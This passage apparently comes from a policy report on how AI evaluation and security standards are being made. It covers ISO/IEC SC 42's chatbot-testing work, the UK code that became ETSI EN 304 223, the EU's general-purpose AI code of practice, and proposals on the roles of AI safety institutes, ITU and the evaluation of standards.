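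SC 42 is a broader forum than MLCommons. Its 49 participating countries hold the votes, and its liaisons include Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, which can object if a company tries to weaken Part 8. But under the division of labour that MLCommons favours, they would debate the procedure while MLCommons kept control of the prompts, the reference models and the boundaries between grades. A company has more to gain from influencing these than from changing the wording of a general requirement.

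The working group could narrow this gap by writing rules about who makes the choices. Part 8 could require a benchmark's operator to publish any financial ties to the developers it grades and the reasons for its grade boundaries, and to let an outside body inspect a sample of the hidden prompts and the evaluator's verdicts. Singapore may soon have suitable inspectors, since IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Inspectors who signed a confidentiality agreement could check for a lenient evaluator or badly chosen prompts without making the test public.

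## Government codes as first drafts: the UK at ETSI and the EU's code for general-purpose AI

SC 42 may need until 2029 to finish its standard on testing chatbots, while a British government code on AI security became a European Standard a little over ten months after it was published. The code is security guidance and contains no method of measurement, but it is relevant here because, unlike NIST's zero drafts and the Network's guide, it has become a formal standard.

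The European Union's code for general-purpose AI covers measurement. Companies can rely on it under EU law until a suitable standard exists, so it partly serves as a standard even though it did not go through a standards body.

### From a ministry to a European Standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted the British code. The department started from guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, had published in November 2023 with its US counterpart and other agencies. DSIT published a first draft for public comment on 15 May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, where it also announced that it planned to submit a revised version to ETSI that September.

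The research DSIT commissioned beforehand consisted of surveys and reviews, not experiments. A survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it found that 47% had no security practices specific to AI. One literature review found 45 distinct recommendations in 67 sources. A risk assessment collected 22 examples of attacks on AI, only a few of which had happened outside demonstrations. This was enough to show what experts already advised, which is mostly what a code of good practice needs.

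The consultation closed on 9 August 2024 with 123 responses, according to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the question about the overall plan, 80% supported it and 11% opposed it. Some opponents saw no need for another standard, while others wanted the requirements to be compulsory immediately. Only 72 respondents gave the location of their headquarters, and about five of those (7%) were in Europe outside the UK. This is little European input for a future European Standard, although some trade associations answered for many members.

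Respondents most often asked for more detail on how to comply. Forty-five percent said the draft was detailed enough, and 32% said it was not. DSIT incorrectly called the 45% a majority, but it still commissioned an implementation guide.

DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. The web page that introduced it, DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), already listed the numbers of the planned ETSI documents, so ETSI had evidently begun preparations. Seventy-four days after the code was published, ETSI completed its version, the technical specification TS 104 223.

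| Date | Text | Principles | Provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2024 | DSIT's draft code | 12 | 73 |
| 31 January 2025 | DSIT's published code | 13 | 72 |
| 15 April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | 13 | 72 |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI EN 304 223 | 13 | 72 |

The provisions are the requirements and recommendations under each principle, and the counts include sub-provisions. The thirteenth principle, which DSIT added after the consultation, covers the disposal of data and models.

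ETSI announced the specification on 23 April 2025 (ETSI, 2025). Upgrading it to a European Standard (EN) required a further procedure, in which national standards bodies from more than 30 European countries gathered comments (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026). The procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard on the last day. It announced the standard on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026).

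Unlike a technical specification, an EN requires national bodies to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The deadline for EN 304 223 was 30 September 2026. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, according to the catalogue entry for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

### What changed on the way

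The first provision on testing shows how little ETSI altered.

| Text | What developers must ensure |
|---|---|
| Draft code | That "no models, applications or systems are released that haven't been tested" in a security assessment |
| Published code | That a security assessment has tested every model, application and system "released to System Operators and/or End-users" |
| TS 104 223 | Same wording as the published code |
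| EN 304 223 | Same wording as the published code |

System operators are organisations that deploy or maintain an AI system. In its revision, DSIT clarified that the requirement applies to products released to system operators or users.

This provision does not specify what to test, how thoroughly to test it or what result is good enough. A developer could meet it with an afternoon of automated scanning or a month of attacks by specialists, and two laboratories that followed it could reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

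The draft code had gone a little further towards measurement. It recommended red-teaming or other adversarial testing, and benchmarking as part of risk management. Some respondents found the testing provisions too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red-teaming. DSIT reduced these provisions to testing before deployment and a recommendation to use independent security testers, and dropped the benchmarking provision because it was too general. By the time ETSI published anything, DSIT had therefore removed the parts that would have needed the most pre-standardization research.

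ETSI's own edits were mostly small. In *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the text of TS 104 223, ETSI changed "UK consumers" to "consumers" and added notes on how the code's roles relate to those in the EU AI Act. It also corrected a sentence in which DSIT had committed to protecting "AI security issues" instead of protecting AI from them.

Other traces of the British text survived both rounds. The European Standard still explains one group of people by referring to what "the voluntary Code" expects. Two cross-references also appear to be swapped. The one on securing data points to the clause on suppliers, and the one on open-source models points to the clause on infrastructure.

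Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) reported that the specification looked indistinguishable from the British code, although ETSI's announcement had not mentioned the UK. ETSI then told the magazine that DSIT and the NCSC had written the "precursor guidance" and called their work "foundational".

The most significant change in the upgrade from TS 104 223 to the EN was that ETSI moved all 21 normative references to the list of informative references, which nobody needs to follow to conform. Normative references are documents that are necessary for applying a specification. The 21 were outside documents, including a beta version of OpenAI's safety framework and guides from Google, Amazon and Cisco, so a company that wanted to conform to the TS would have depended on texts that other companies could rewrite or withdraw. The 72 provisions kept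 the same wording.

### Why the British code moved quickly

ETSI already had a suitable committee, so DSIT did not have to persuade anyone to set one up. The technical committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence first met in December 2023, five months before DSIT published its draft, and took over the work programme of an earlier ETSI group. Its members already knew the subject. Cadzow (2025), the committee's chair, counted 16 publications in its first 18 months.

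DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. Some respondents wanted DSIT to work through other standards bodies instead. SC 42, for example, would have given countries outside Europe a vote, but would probably have taken longer.

The government also kept working on the text after handing it over. NCSC's slide deck *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* lists further consultation with industry, other governments, CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC to prepare the upgrade to an EN. The implementation guide also went to ETSI and became a technical report, TR 104 128. Like NIST's zero drafts, the code used "shall" and "should" from the beginning, so the committee did not have to turn general advice into requirements.

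DSIT promised to update its code to match whatever ETSI adopted. This gave ETSI's members some assurance that companies would not face two diverging texts. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* still described the update as coming soon.

Finally, the requirements needed little new science. Most of them tell organisations to keep an inventory of their models and data, train staff, log activity, publish a way to report vulnerabilities or prepare for incidents. A committee can argue about whether an inventory is worth the effort, but it does not need several laboratories to establish that an organisation can keep one. A measurement method would need testing in several laboratories even with strong government support.

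One provision of the EN requires developers and system operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but an assessor's verdict will depend on which attacks the assessor tries and for how long. ETSI is addressing assessment in a companion document, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK. The companion document will probably be harder to write than the EN, because it has to deal with questions that DSIT avoided when it cut the provisions on red-teaming.

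### Codes, harmonised standards and the AI Act

The EU's code has a firmer legal basis. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. These obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

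One of the extra duties is to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few protocols in this field are standardized, so the Act gives providers three ways to show that they comply.

| Route | What the provider does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Follows a code that the Commission has found adequate | Can use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published |
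| Harmonised standard | Follows the standard | Presumption of conformity for the obligations that the standard covers |
| Other means | Designs its own approach | Has to show the Commission that the approach is adequate |

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI adopts at the Commission's request to support EU law. *Presumption of conformity* means authorities treat a provider that meets the standard as complying with the matching legal obligations unless evidence shows otherwise. The presumption takes effect once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.

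If a provider followed a harmonised standard that covered model evaluation but not incident reporting, the Commission would presume that its evaluations comply, but the provider would still have to show that its incident reporting does. A provider that follows the code instead has a recognised way to show that it complies, but the Act does not give it this presumption.

Meeting a European Standard does not by itself give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ETSI presents EN 304 223 as supporting the Act's cyber security provisions, but EVS's entry for the standard lists no EU directive or regulation. A company that meets EN 304 223 may well be more secure, but EU regulators will not necessarily presume that it complies with the Act.

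The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly a thousand participants could comment on successive versions. The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but it appeared on 10 July, 23 days before the obligations began to apply. The Commission endorsed it as adequate at the start of August. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

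### What the EU code requires of an evaluation

The Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. It requires rigorous evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For each quality, it gives examples of suitable evidence instead of a fixed procedure.

*Internal validity* means the result is true within the test and does not come from a fault in the method. Evaluators can support it by using large enough samples, checking statistical significance and power, keeping test questions out of training data, repeating runs under varied conditions, and reading the model's outputs closely. If people label the answers, evaluators also need to guard against bias, such as by hiding which model produced each answer.

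The hypothetical virology laboratory could check for leaked questions by writing 100 new ones of the same difficulty. Suppose the model gets 70% of the old questions right and 55% of the new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.068

so the gap of 15 points is about 2.2 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a leak. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect that really exists. If the true gap is 15 points, a comparison of this size has only about a 60% chance of finding a significant difference. The laboratory would need about 160 questions in each set to raise that to 80%. Without the power calculation, it could easily mistake a small test that found nothing for proof that no questions had leaked.

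*External validity* means that the result is a good enough guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Evaluators can document the test environment, explain how it differs from real conditions and use a variety of environments. The virology laboratory would have to disclose that its exam does not involve cell cultures, equipment or novices.

Comparing exam scores with trials of how much each model helps novices would give better evidence. The two methods would rank five models in the same order by chance only once in 120 times. But to rank the models with any confidence, the laboratory would need hundreds of participants for each one. A provider with a legal deadline is much more likely to write a page about the limits of its exam than to run these trials.

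The EU code defines *reproducibility* as getting consistent results with the same data, code, computing methods and test conditions. Evaluators can show it through peer review, by having independent outsiders successfully repeat the work, or by giving the AI Office enough data, code and documentation to check it. They can also use public tools and technical standards for evaluation where these exist.

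The code's definition uses the weaker meaning common in machine learning, so a provider could satisfy the code with a method that a metrologist would reject. The definition is reasonable for a regulator checking one company's work, but a standards committee that copied it would leave out the comparison between laboratories, which matters most for a written method.

Other requirements in the chapter could help fill this gap. Providers must use elicitation strong enough to match what a realistic attacker could achieve, and they must generally involve independent external evaluators. Exceptions include cases where the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or where the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. An external evaluator who repeated some of the provider's tests from the written description would supply a second laboratory's result. But evaluators often run different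 tests to find problems the provider missed, which is probably better for safety but doesn't show whether the provider's results can be reproduced.

### The standard that is supposed to follow

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects by the end of April 2025. The request covered high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, but not general-purpose models. The two bodies gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. In May 2026, when ETSI described its own standard, JTC 21 was still developing the standards meant to support the Act.

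Because of the delay, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply in August 2026. They would instead apply once standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. When the Commission made this proposal, the obligations on general-purpose models, for which providers could use the code, had already been in force for three months.

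The Act anticipates a separate request for standards on general-purpose models, but the Commission had not made one when the code appeared. If a committee had started that month and taken as long as SC 42 did on the second part of its testing series, it would have finished in April 2029. JTC 21's record on high-risk systems gives little reason to expect faster work. The code's definitions of validity and reproducibility could therefore guide companies for years before any standards committee votes on them.

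The Commission can also adopt *common specifications*, technical rules that it writes itself, if standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver an inadequate text. These specifications also give a presumption of conformity. The possibility puts some pressure on the committees, but adopting common specifications would take measurement even further from the usual consensus process.

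### Settling the content before the vote

A detailed government code, like a zero draft, can settle most of a standard's content before the people who are supposed to reach consensus have met. The British case partly supports this objection. DSIT fixed the 72 provisions in January 2025, and neither ETSI's committee nor the national bodies added or removed any. They may have agreed with the text, but DSIT had already removed the provisions on red-teaming after hearing from only a few Europeans outside the UK, and a delegation would have found it hard to restore them.

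In the EU, the pressure to keep the code's content will come from the companies that follow it. By the time a committee begins work on a standard for general-purpose models, providers will have built their evaluations, records and contracts around the code. If the committee then adopted the metrologist's meaning of reproducibility, those providers would have to start paying for comparisons between laboratories, which would give them a good commercial reason to defend the code's weaker definition, whatever its scientific merits.

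The usual defence of writing a code first is that standards committees were too slow. This is convincing for the EU, where the obligations for general-purpose AI were due to apply in August 2025 whether or not a standard existed. Without the code, each provider would have had to work out its own way to comply, and the AI Office would have had to judge each one separately. The code's drafters also consulted far more people than a typical standards working group contains.

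The reply is weaker for the UK, which had no legal deadline to meet. Its code was voluntary, and ETSI's committee was already working when DSIT began its consultation. DSIT could have brought the committee a shorter outline and let its members write the provisions. Most of the requirements are conventional, so the result might not have been very different, but other countries would have had more say in it.

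An early mistake would do more harm in a measurement definition than in a security requirement. A security code that requires a useless inventory wastes some of companies' time, and a later edition can drop the requirement. But if a code defines a measurement badly, companies and regulators will build up years of results that they cannot compare, and results from before and after a correction will not be comparable either. The Commission could reduce this risk by having several laboratories apply the code's evaluation requirements to the same model now, while the definitions are still fairly easy to change.

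## Who should take the work to the standards bodies

A British ministry took its security code to ETSI, and Singapore's government took its testing methods to SC 42. AI safety institutes did not lead either effort, although they have run many of the experiments on measuring advanced AI. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide the work among the institutes, national governments and standards bodies.

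### Three groups of countries

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that the institutes are well placed to contribute because they are government bodies with technical experts, already cooperate across borders, and can bring together companies and researchers in their own countries. She compares three groups of countries in which the institutes could work on standards.

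Fort rates each group on three criteria. *Responsiveness* is how quickly it can write and revise standards. *Legitimacy* depends on whether a broad range of interested parties takes part and whether the relevant countries endorse the result. *Expertise* is the technical knowledge needed to write requirements that someone can check.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
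|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Testing, safety thresholds, management processes |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Processes that build trust, such as incident response |
| Full membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology, connections between systems |

Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration at an AI summit in May 2024. Fort expects the signatories to work quickly because they are few and politically close. She rates them lower on legitimacy because most are rich, and because China and the established standards development organizations might resist their standards. Other countries might still copy those standards, which she calls "the AISI effect".

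The Network is nearly the same group, since nine of its ten members, all but Kenya, signed the declaration. The Network finished its guide to automated evaluation about seven months after the San Diego workshops, which supports Fort's high rating for responsiveness. But the guide contains no safety thresholds, which are Fort's example of what this group could do well, and it doesn't cover the interpretation of results. The members worked quickly partly because they chose an easier subject.

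Fort rates the United States and China high for expertise because both have strong AI researchers and many people who know standards work. Direct talks could be faster than the ISO process, but China might not want to join a forum full of American allies, and American officials distrust China's conduct in international organisations. Fort's medium rating for legitimacy is hard to justify. She expects the two governments to negotiate in private, mostly without companies, civil society or poorer countries, yet she rates them as more legitimate than eleven governments working together. China's endorsement would matter a great deal, but it meets only half of her definition of legitimacy.

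In SC 42, the institutes would have the smallest role, as advisers to their national standards bodies or as nominated experts. Fort rates SC 42's expertise as low because national standards bodies cover every subject and depend on others for advice about AI. If most of that advice comes from companies, the companies can control the result, so she wants the institutes to become the main advisers. Her rating is more accurate for the national bodies, which vote, than for the experts who write the drafts, some of whom are NIST staff.

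Fort would have left testing to the Seoul signatories, but Singapore took its proposal for Part 8 of the testing series directly to SC 42. According to Indiplomacy, representatives from more than 35 countries, including the United States and China, attended the meeting where Singapore announced the proposal. SC 42 can therefore take on measurement, and the two rivals already meet there. Fort's low rating of SC 42's responsiveness still looks right, since Part 8 may not appear until 2029.

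Fort does not think anyone has to choose a single group. For example, the Seoul signatories could write a standard and later submit it to SC 42. VAMAS worked in a similar way, but its agreements with ISO and IEC gave its results a route to publication, and the Network has no known agreement of that kind.

### ITU's focus groups

Fort considers ISO and IEC more promising than ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency. She cites criticism that ITU's procedures are too lax and let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and notes that some major American companies have stopped taking part. ITU's advantages are its 194 member states and its focus groups, which are a formal stage for pre-standardization research.

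ITU's standards are called Recommendations, and its permanent study groups write them. A focus group does preparatory work for a study group. According to ITU's *Focus Groups*, a focus group can start quickly, without waiting for the study group's next formal meeting, and can choose its own leaders, working methods, funding and types of output. When it finishes, the study group can turn the focus group's texts into Recommendations through ITU's usual approval procedure.

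The drawback of this freedom is that study groups have commonly had to rework focus groups' texts, because many participants had never written a technical specification. ITU (2024) acknowledges this in its current rules for focus groups, which now include guidelines for handing the texts over.

The longest test of the method for AI measurement was the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health, which ITU ran with the World Health Organization (WHO) from July 2018 to September 2023. Its founding white paper, ITU's *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2018), promised a standardized assessment framework with open benchmarks for uses such as diagnosis and triage. Under its terms of reference, the group was also to benchmark candidate algorithms and report the results.

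More than 1,000 experts took part, according to ITU's final report, *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*. Seven working groups wrote general guidance on subjects such as ethics and clinical evaluation. Another 24 groups applied this guidance to particular medical uses, including dermatology, malaria and dentistry.

The focus group also built a prototype software platform for benchmarking. Users could store medical data on it, organise the experts who label the data, test an algorithm for bias and robustness, and produce a report. Nine of the medical groups used it in trial audits, where they learned to check their tools against technical, clinical and regulatory requirements. As a result, they described their datasets more clearly and consistently. These audits mainly tested the procedure. Before it could become a measurement standard, several laboratories would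 have to audit the same algorithm independently and compare their results.

After five years, the focus group submitted 36 documents to its parent study group as material for standards, and WHO also published some of them. The study group still had to approve any text before it could become a Recommendation. In the final report, ITU calls the documents a solid starting point for a benchmarking framework but says the work is "far from complete". The focus group did not address large language models, because they became popular only when it was about to close. ITU, WHO and the UN's intellectual property agency set up a successor to the group.

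ITU returned to AI testing in July 2025, with workshops at its AI for Good summit. Participants pointed out that standards bodies use vocabularies that only partly overlap, and suggested mapping them into one open glossary. They also noted that developers now update models weekly, so annual certificates soon go out of date. In its conclusions, ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* calls for identifying gaps in standards and beginning pre-standardization work on AI testing, with reproducibility as an important goal. Participants in a separate discussion at the summit proposed technical reports on testing environments and protocols, and suggested that ITU focus groups could host the early discussions.

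The workshop concluded that ITU could take a leading role, but ITU was also the host. A follow-up workshop on benchmarking took place on 10 July 2026. RCC, a regional communications body that took part, reports in *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026) that much of it concerned using AI to write and run tests, which is a different subject from testing AI. The workshop's outcomes went to ITU's Study Group 11 (ITU, 2026).

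In late November 2026, sixteen months after the workshop's call, ITU listed five active focus groups, on energy, smart cities, digital identity, embodied AI and telecommunication networks. None was on AI testing. ITU can create a focus group quickly, so the delay probably reflects a lack of agreement or interest among its members.

### What fifty standards experts said

Whichever body takes up the work will have to decide which properties of AI it can standardize. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) studies this question by examining fairness in language models. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including standards writers in SDOs, people from competing organisations such as consortia, and users of standards in government and business. They sought a wide range of views rather than a representative sample, and they do not report how many interviewees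 held each view. ISO funded the research, although the findings are not especially favourable to ISO.

The interviewees generally respected the SDOs' procedures and thought standards could help make language models fairer. But many doubted that technical committees could settle disputes about values. One gave the example of the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate indicates possible discrimination if it is less than 80% of the most favoured group's rate.

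Suppose an employer uses a language model to shortlist job applicants, and it selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The women's rate is 0.38 / 0.50 = 76% of the men's, so the result fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 80%. If the model had selected 42 women, the ratio would be 84% and the result would pass. Two laboratories with the same records would calculate the same ratios, but they might not agree that 84% is fair. According to the interviewee, deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain because British equality law is different.

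Fairness is harder to measure when a model writes text, because a story or a reference letter has no selection rate. Evaluators first have to decide what would make the text unfair. The ISO/IEC report TR 24027 treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy, which makes bias easier to measure but leaves open what is fair.

Part of safety measurement has a similar problem. In the Network's multilingual test, annotators' judgments of whether an answer was acceptable sometimes depended on their country. But people with different values can usually agree on whether a novice completed a laboratory procedure with a model's help, because that is a question of fact. They may still disagree about how much help is too much. A standard could therefore specify how to measure and report this help, and let each government set the acceptable limit.

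In one of the three futures Roberts and Ziosi consider for the SDOs, new organisations replace them, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards. They think this is less likely to work for AI, because computers cannot exchange data without common standards, but a company can sell a model without meeting any safety standard and so has less reason to help write a strict one. In another, the SDOs make more use of their fast procedures, but this would weaken the consensus that gives standards their authority, and the SDOs would still be slower than a consortium.

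Roberts and Ziosi prefer to divide the work. Standards development organizations (SDOs) would standardize well-established, "trailing-edge" subjects, especially management processes, while consortia and AI safety institutes would write the detailed methods for "leading-edge" ones. MLCommons already had a formal link to the ISO/IEC committees, but Roberts and Ziosi found the institutes' links with SDOs appeared weak.

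Part 8 roughly follows this division. It has the same drawback as the version MLCommons favours, because the organisations that make most of the choices that affect a score are less open than SC 42, and some have members whose models are being tested.

### Objections to a larger role for the institutes

Fort acknowledges that most institutes had no mandate to work on standards in 2024 and would need more staff to do so. Their governments would have to keep supporting this work for years. The American institute has had three names in about three years, and SC 42 took longer than that to produce Part 2 of its testing series. A new name often comes with new priorities, though not necessarily with less money.

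An institute does not need a mandate to write standards if another part of government can take its results to an SDO. Singapore's proposal for Part 8, for example, cites the Network's joint tests, but someone who had run the tests would probably have made better use of the findings. The least demanding remedy is for each government to nominate one or two people from its institute to the working group, which would take modest staff time and no new organisation.

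A standard from a small group of rich countries may also lack legitimacy, however good it is. Fort proposes submitting it to SC 42, where every participating country has a vote. That helps, but others have already shaped the text by then, as with NIST's zero drafts. Adding members to the small group does not solve the problem either unless they share the work equally, as Kenya's limited role in the Network's joint tests shows.

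Repeating the measurements in other countries can also build trust in a method. If laboratories in Brazil and India follow the written method and get the same results as the institutes, their governments have a reason to accept it regardless of who wrote it. If the results differ, the committee learns about the problem before it votes. The laboratories need access to the models to run these tests, and participants at ITU's 2025 discussion described that access as limited and unequal.

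Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also worried that standards cannot keep up with the technology. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 specification on treating unwanted bias, does not specifically address language models, although ChatGPT had been available since late 2022. Most of the research on reducing bias had dealt with systems that sort people or things into categories. But standardizing early, like the EU's code, risks getting companies used to a weak method that they will then defend.

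Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies and regulators will measure AI with or without a standard. Technical specifications partly answer the objection, since committees expect to revise them. Fort notes that SDOs typically revise standards every five years, but a committee can start earlier. The objection applies most to naming a particular benchmark or setting a pass mark. It applies much less to requiring evaluators to report their prompts, number of runs and uncertainty, because that rule would still be useful if every current benchmark fell out of use.

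The last objection is that some groups have more resources to take part than others. One interviewee said large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some interviewees said large companies place experts on several national committees at once, which gives them influence over more than one country's vote. Delegations from poorer countries are smaller and often abstain.

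Roberts and Ziosi recommend better training and small, continuing grants for academics and people from poorer countries. The experience of ITU's health group suggests that grants matter more than free entry. Anyone could join the group for free, but it still relied on two grants that Fondation Botnar gave ITU to organise meetings with participants from low- and middle-income countries and to build the group's software.

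Wider participation can slow a committee down. Some interviewees complained that people who attended irregularly reopened questions the others had nearly settled. With its zero drafts, NIST tries to avoid this by collecting opinions before the committee starts. But some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that only full participation would give them real influence. They have a point, because someone who only comments on an early draft cannot object when the committee later changes it. Grants lasting as long as the project would help with both problems, since the same people could attend throughout.

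### How to tell whether a standard worked

All these proposals assume that the resulting standards will do some good. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026), an emeritus professor at New York University, proposes a way to find out whether they do. She wrote the paper for NIST, but its views are not necessarily NIST's. She adapts methods economists use to judge social programmes, and says nobody has yet applied this approach to standards.

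Lane starts with a theory of change, which sets out how an activity is supposed to lead to a result. It has five links. For Part 8, they might look like this:

| Link | In a standard on testing chatbots | Data to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time, earlier research, existing metrics | Who contributed, and which studies they used |
| Activities | Drafting, commenting and voting | Length of each stage, attendance |
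| Outputs | The published standard | Date and contents |
| Outcomes | Laboratories adopt it and get more comparable results | Signs of adoption, differences between laboratories' scores |
| Goals | Safer chatbots, justified trust, cheaper testing | Harmful failures after release, cost of tests |

An SDO controls only the first three links. It can produce a standard on time and with wide participation, but the standard will have no effect if nobody uses it. Lane therefore treats adoption as the main outcome to measure. She suggests counting purchases, downloads and citations, surveying likely users, and checking whether published material follows the standard. The number of laboratories accredited to use a test procedure would be another sign of adoption.

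Some of these signs are more informative than others. A company may buy a standard and ignore it, or follow it because a customer has copied its requirements into a contract. For Part 8, checking a sample of published test reports against the standard would show much more than sales figures would.

Even widespread adoption does not prove that a standard caused an improvement. Lane wants evaluators to estimate the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the standard or with a different one. Suppose 20 laboratories test the same chatbot before Part 8 appears and again two years afterwards. Ten of them adopt the standard, and the standard deviation of their scores falls from 6 points to 3. Among the ten that do not adopt it, the standard deviation falls from 6 to 5, perhaps because everyone has better software. The estimated effect of the standard is then

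(6 − 3) − (6 − 5) = 2 points

instead of the 3 points that a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest. Economists call this method *difference in differences*.

The estimate could still be wrong because careful laboratories may be more likely to adopt the standard and might have improved anyway. Lane recommends comparing groups that differ only because of some outside factor, such as a law that requires the standard in one country but not in a similar one. Ten laboratories per group are also too few. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation of 3 points runs from about 2 to 5.5, so an effect of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

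The final link, from outcomes to goals, is the hardest to test. A company may use several standards at once, and its products may become safer for reasons unrelated to any of them. The benefits may also take a long time to appear. Lane notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to produce benefits, though she thinks benefits could come sooner in AI because the field moves quickly. She accepts that a full evaluation will sometimes be impossible because there are too few cases or too many other influences.

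Lane is less cautious in one passage, writing that standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably" increase innovation and trust. An evaluation should test that claim instead of assuming it. She also notes that governments can use standards to keep out foreign competitors, so evaluators should look for harm as well as benefits. She recommends that independent outsiders do the evaluation.

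Lane also wants data collection to start before a standard takes effect, because researchers cannot easily reconstruct a baseline afterwards. The Network's first joint test included only three laboratories, too few for a baseline. SC 42 still has time to arrange a larger comparison before it publishes Part 8, and the working group could use the results to improve the draft.
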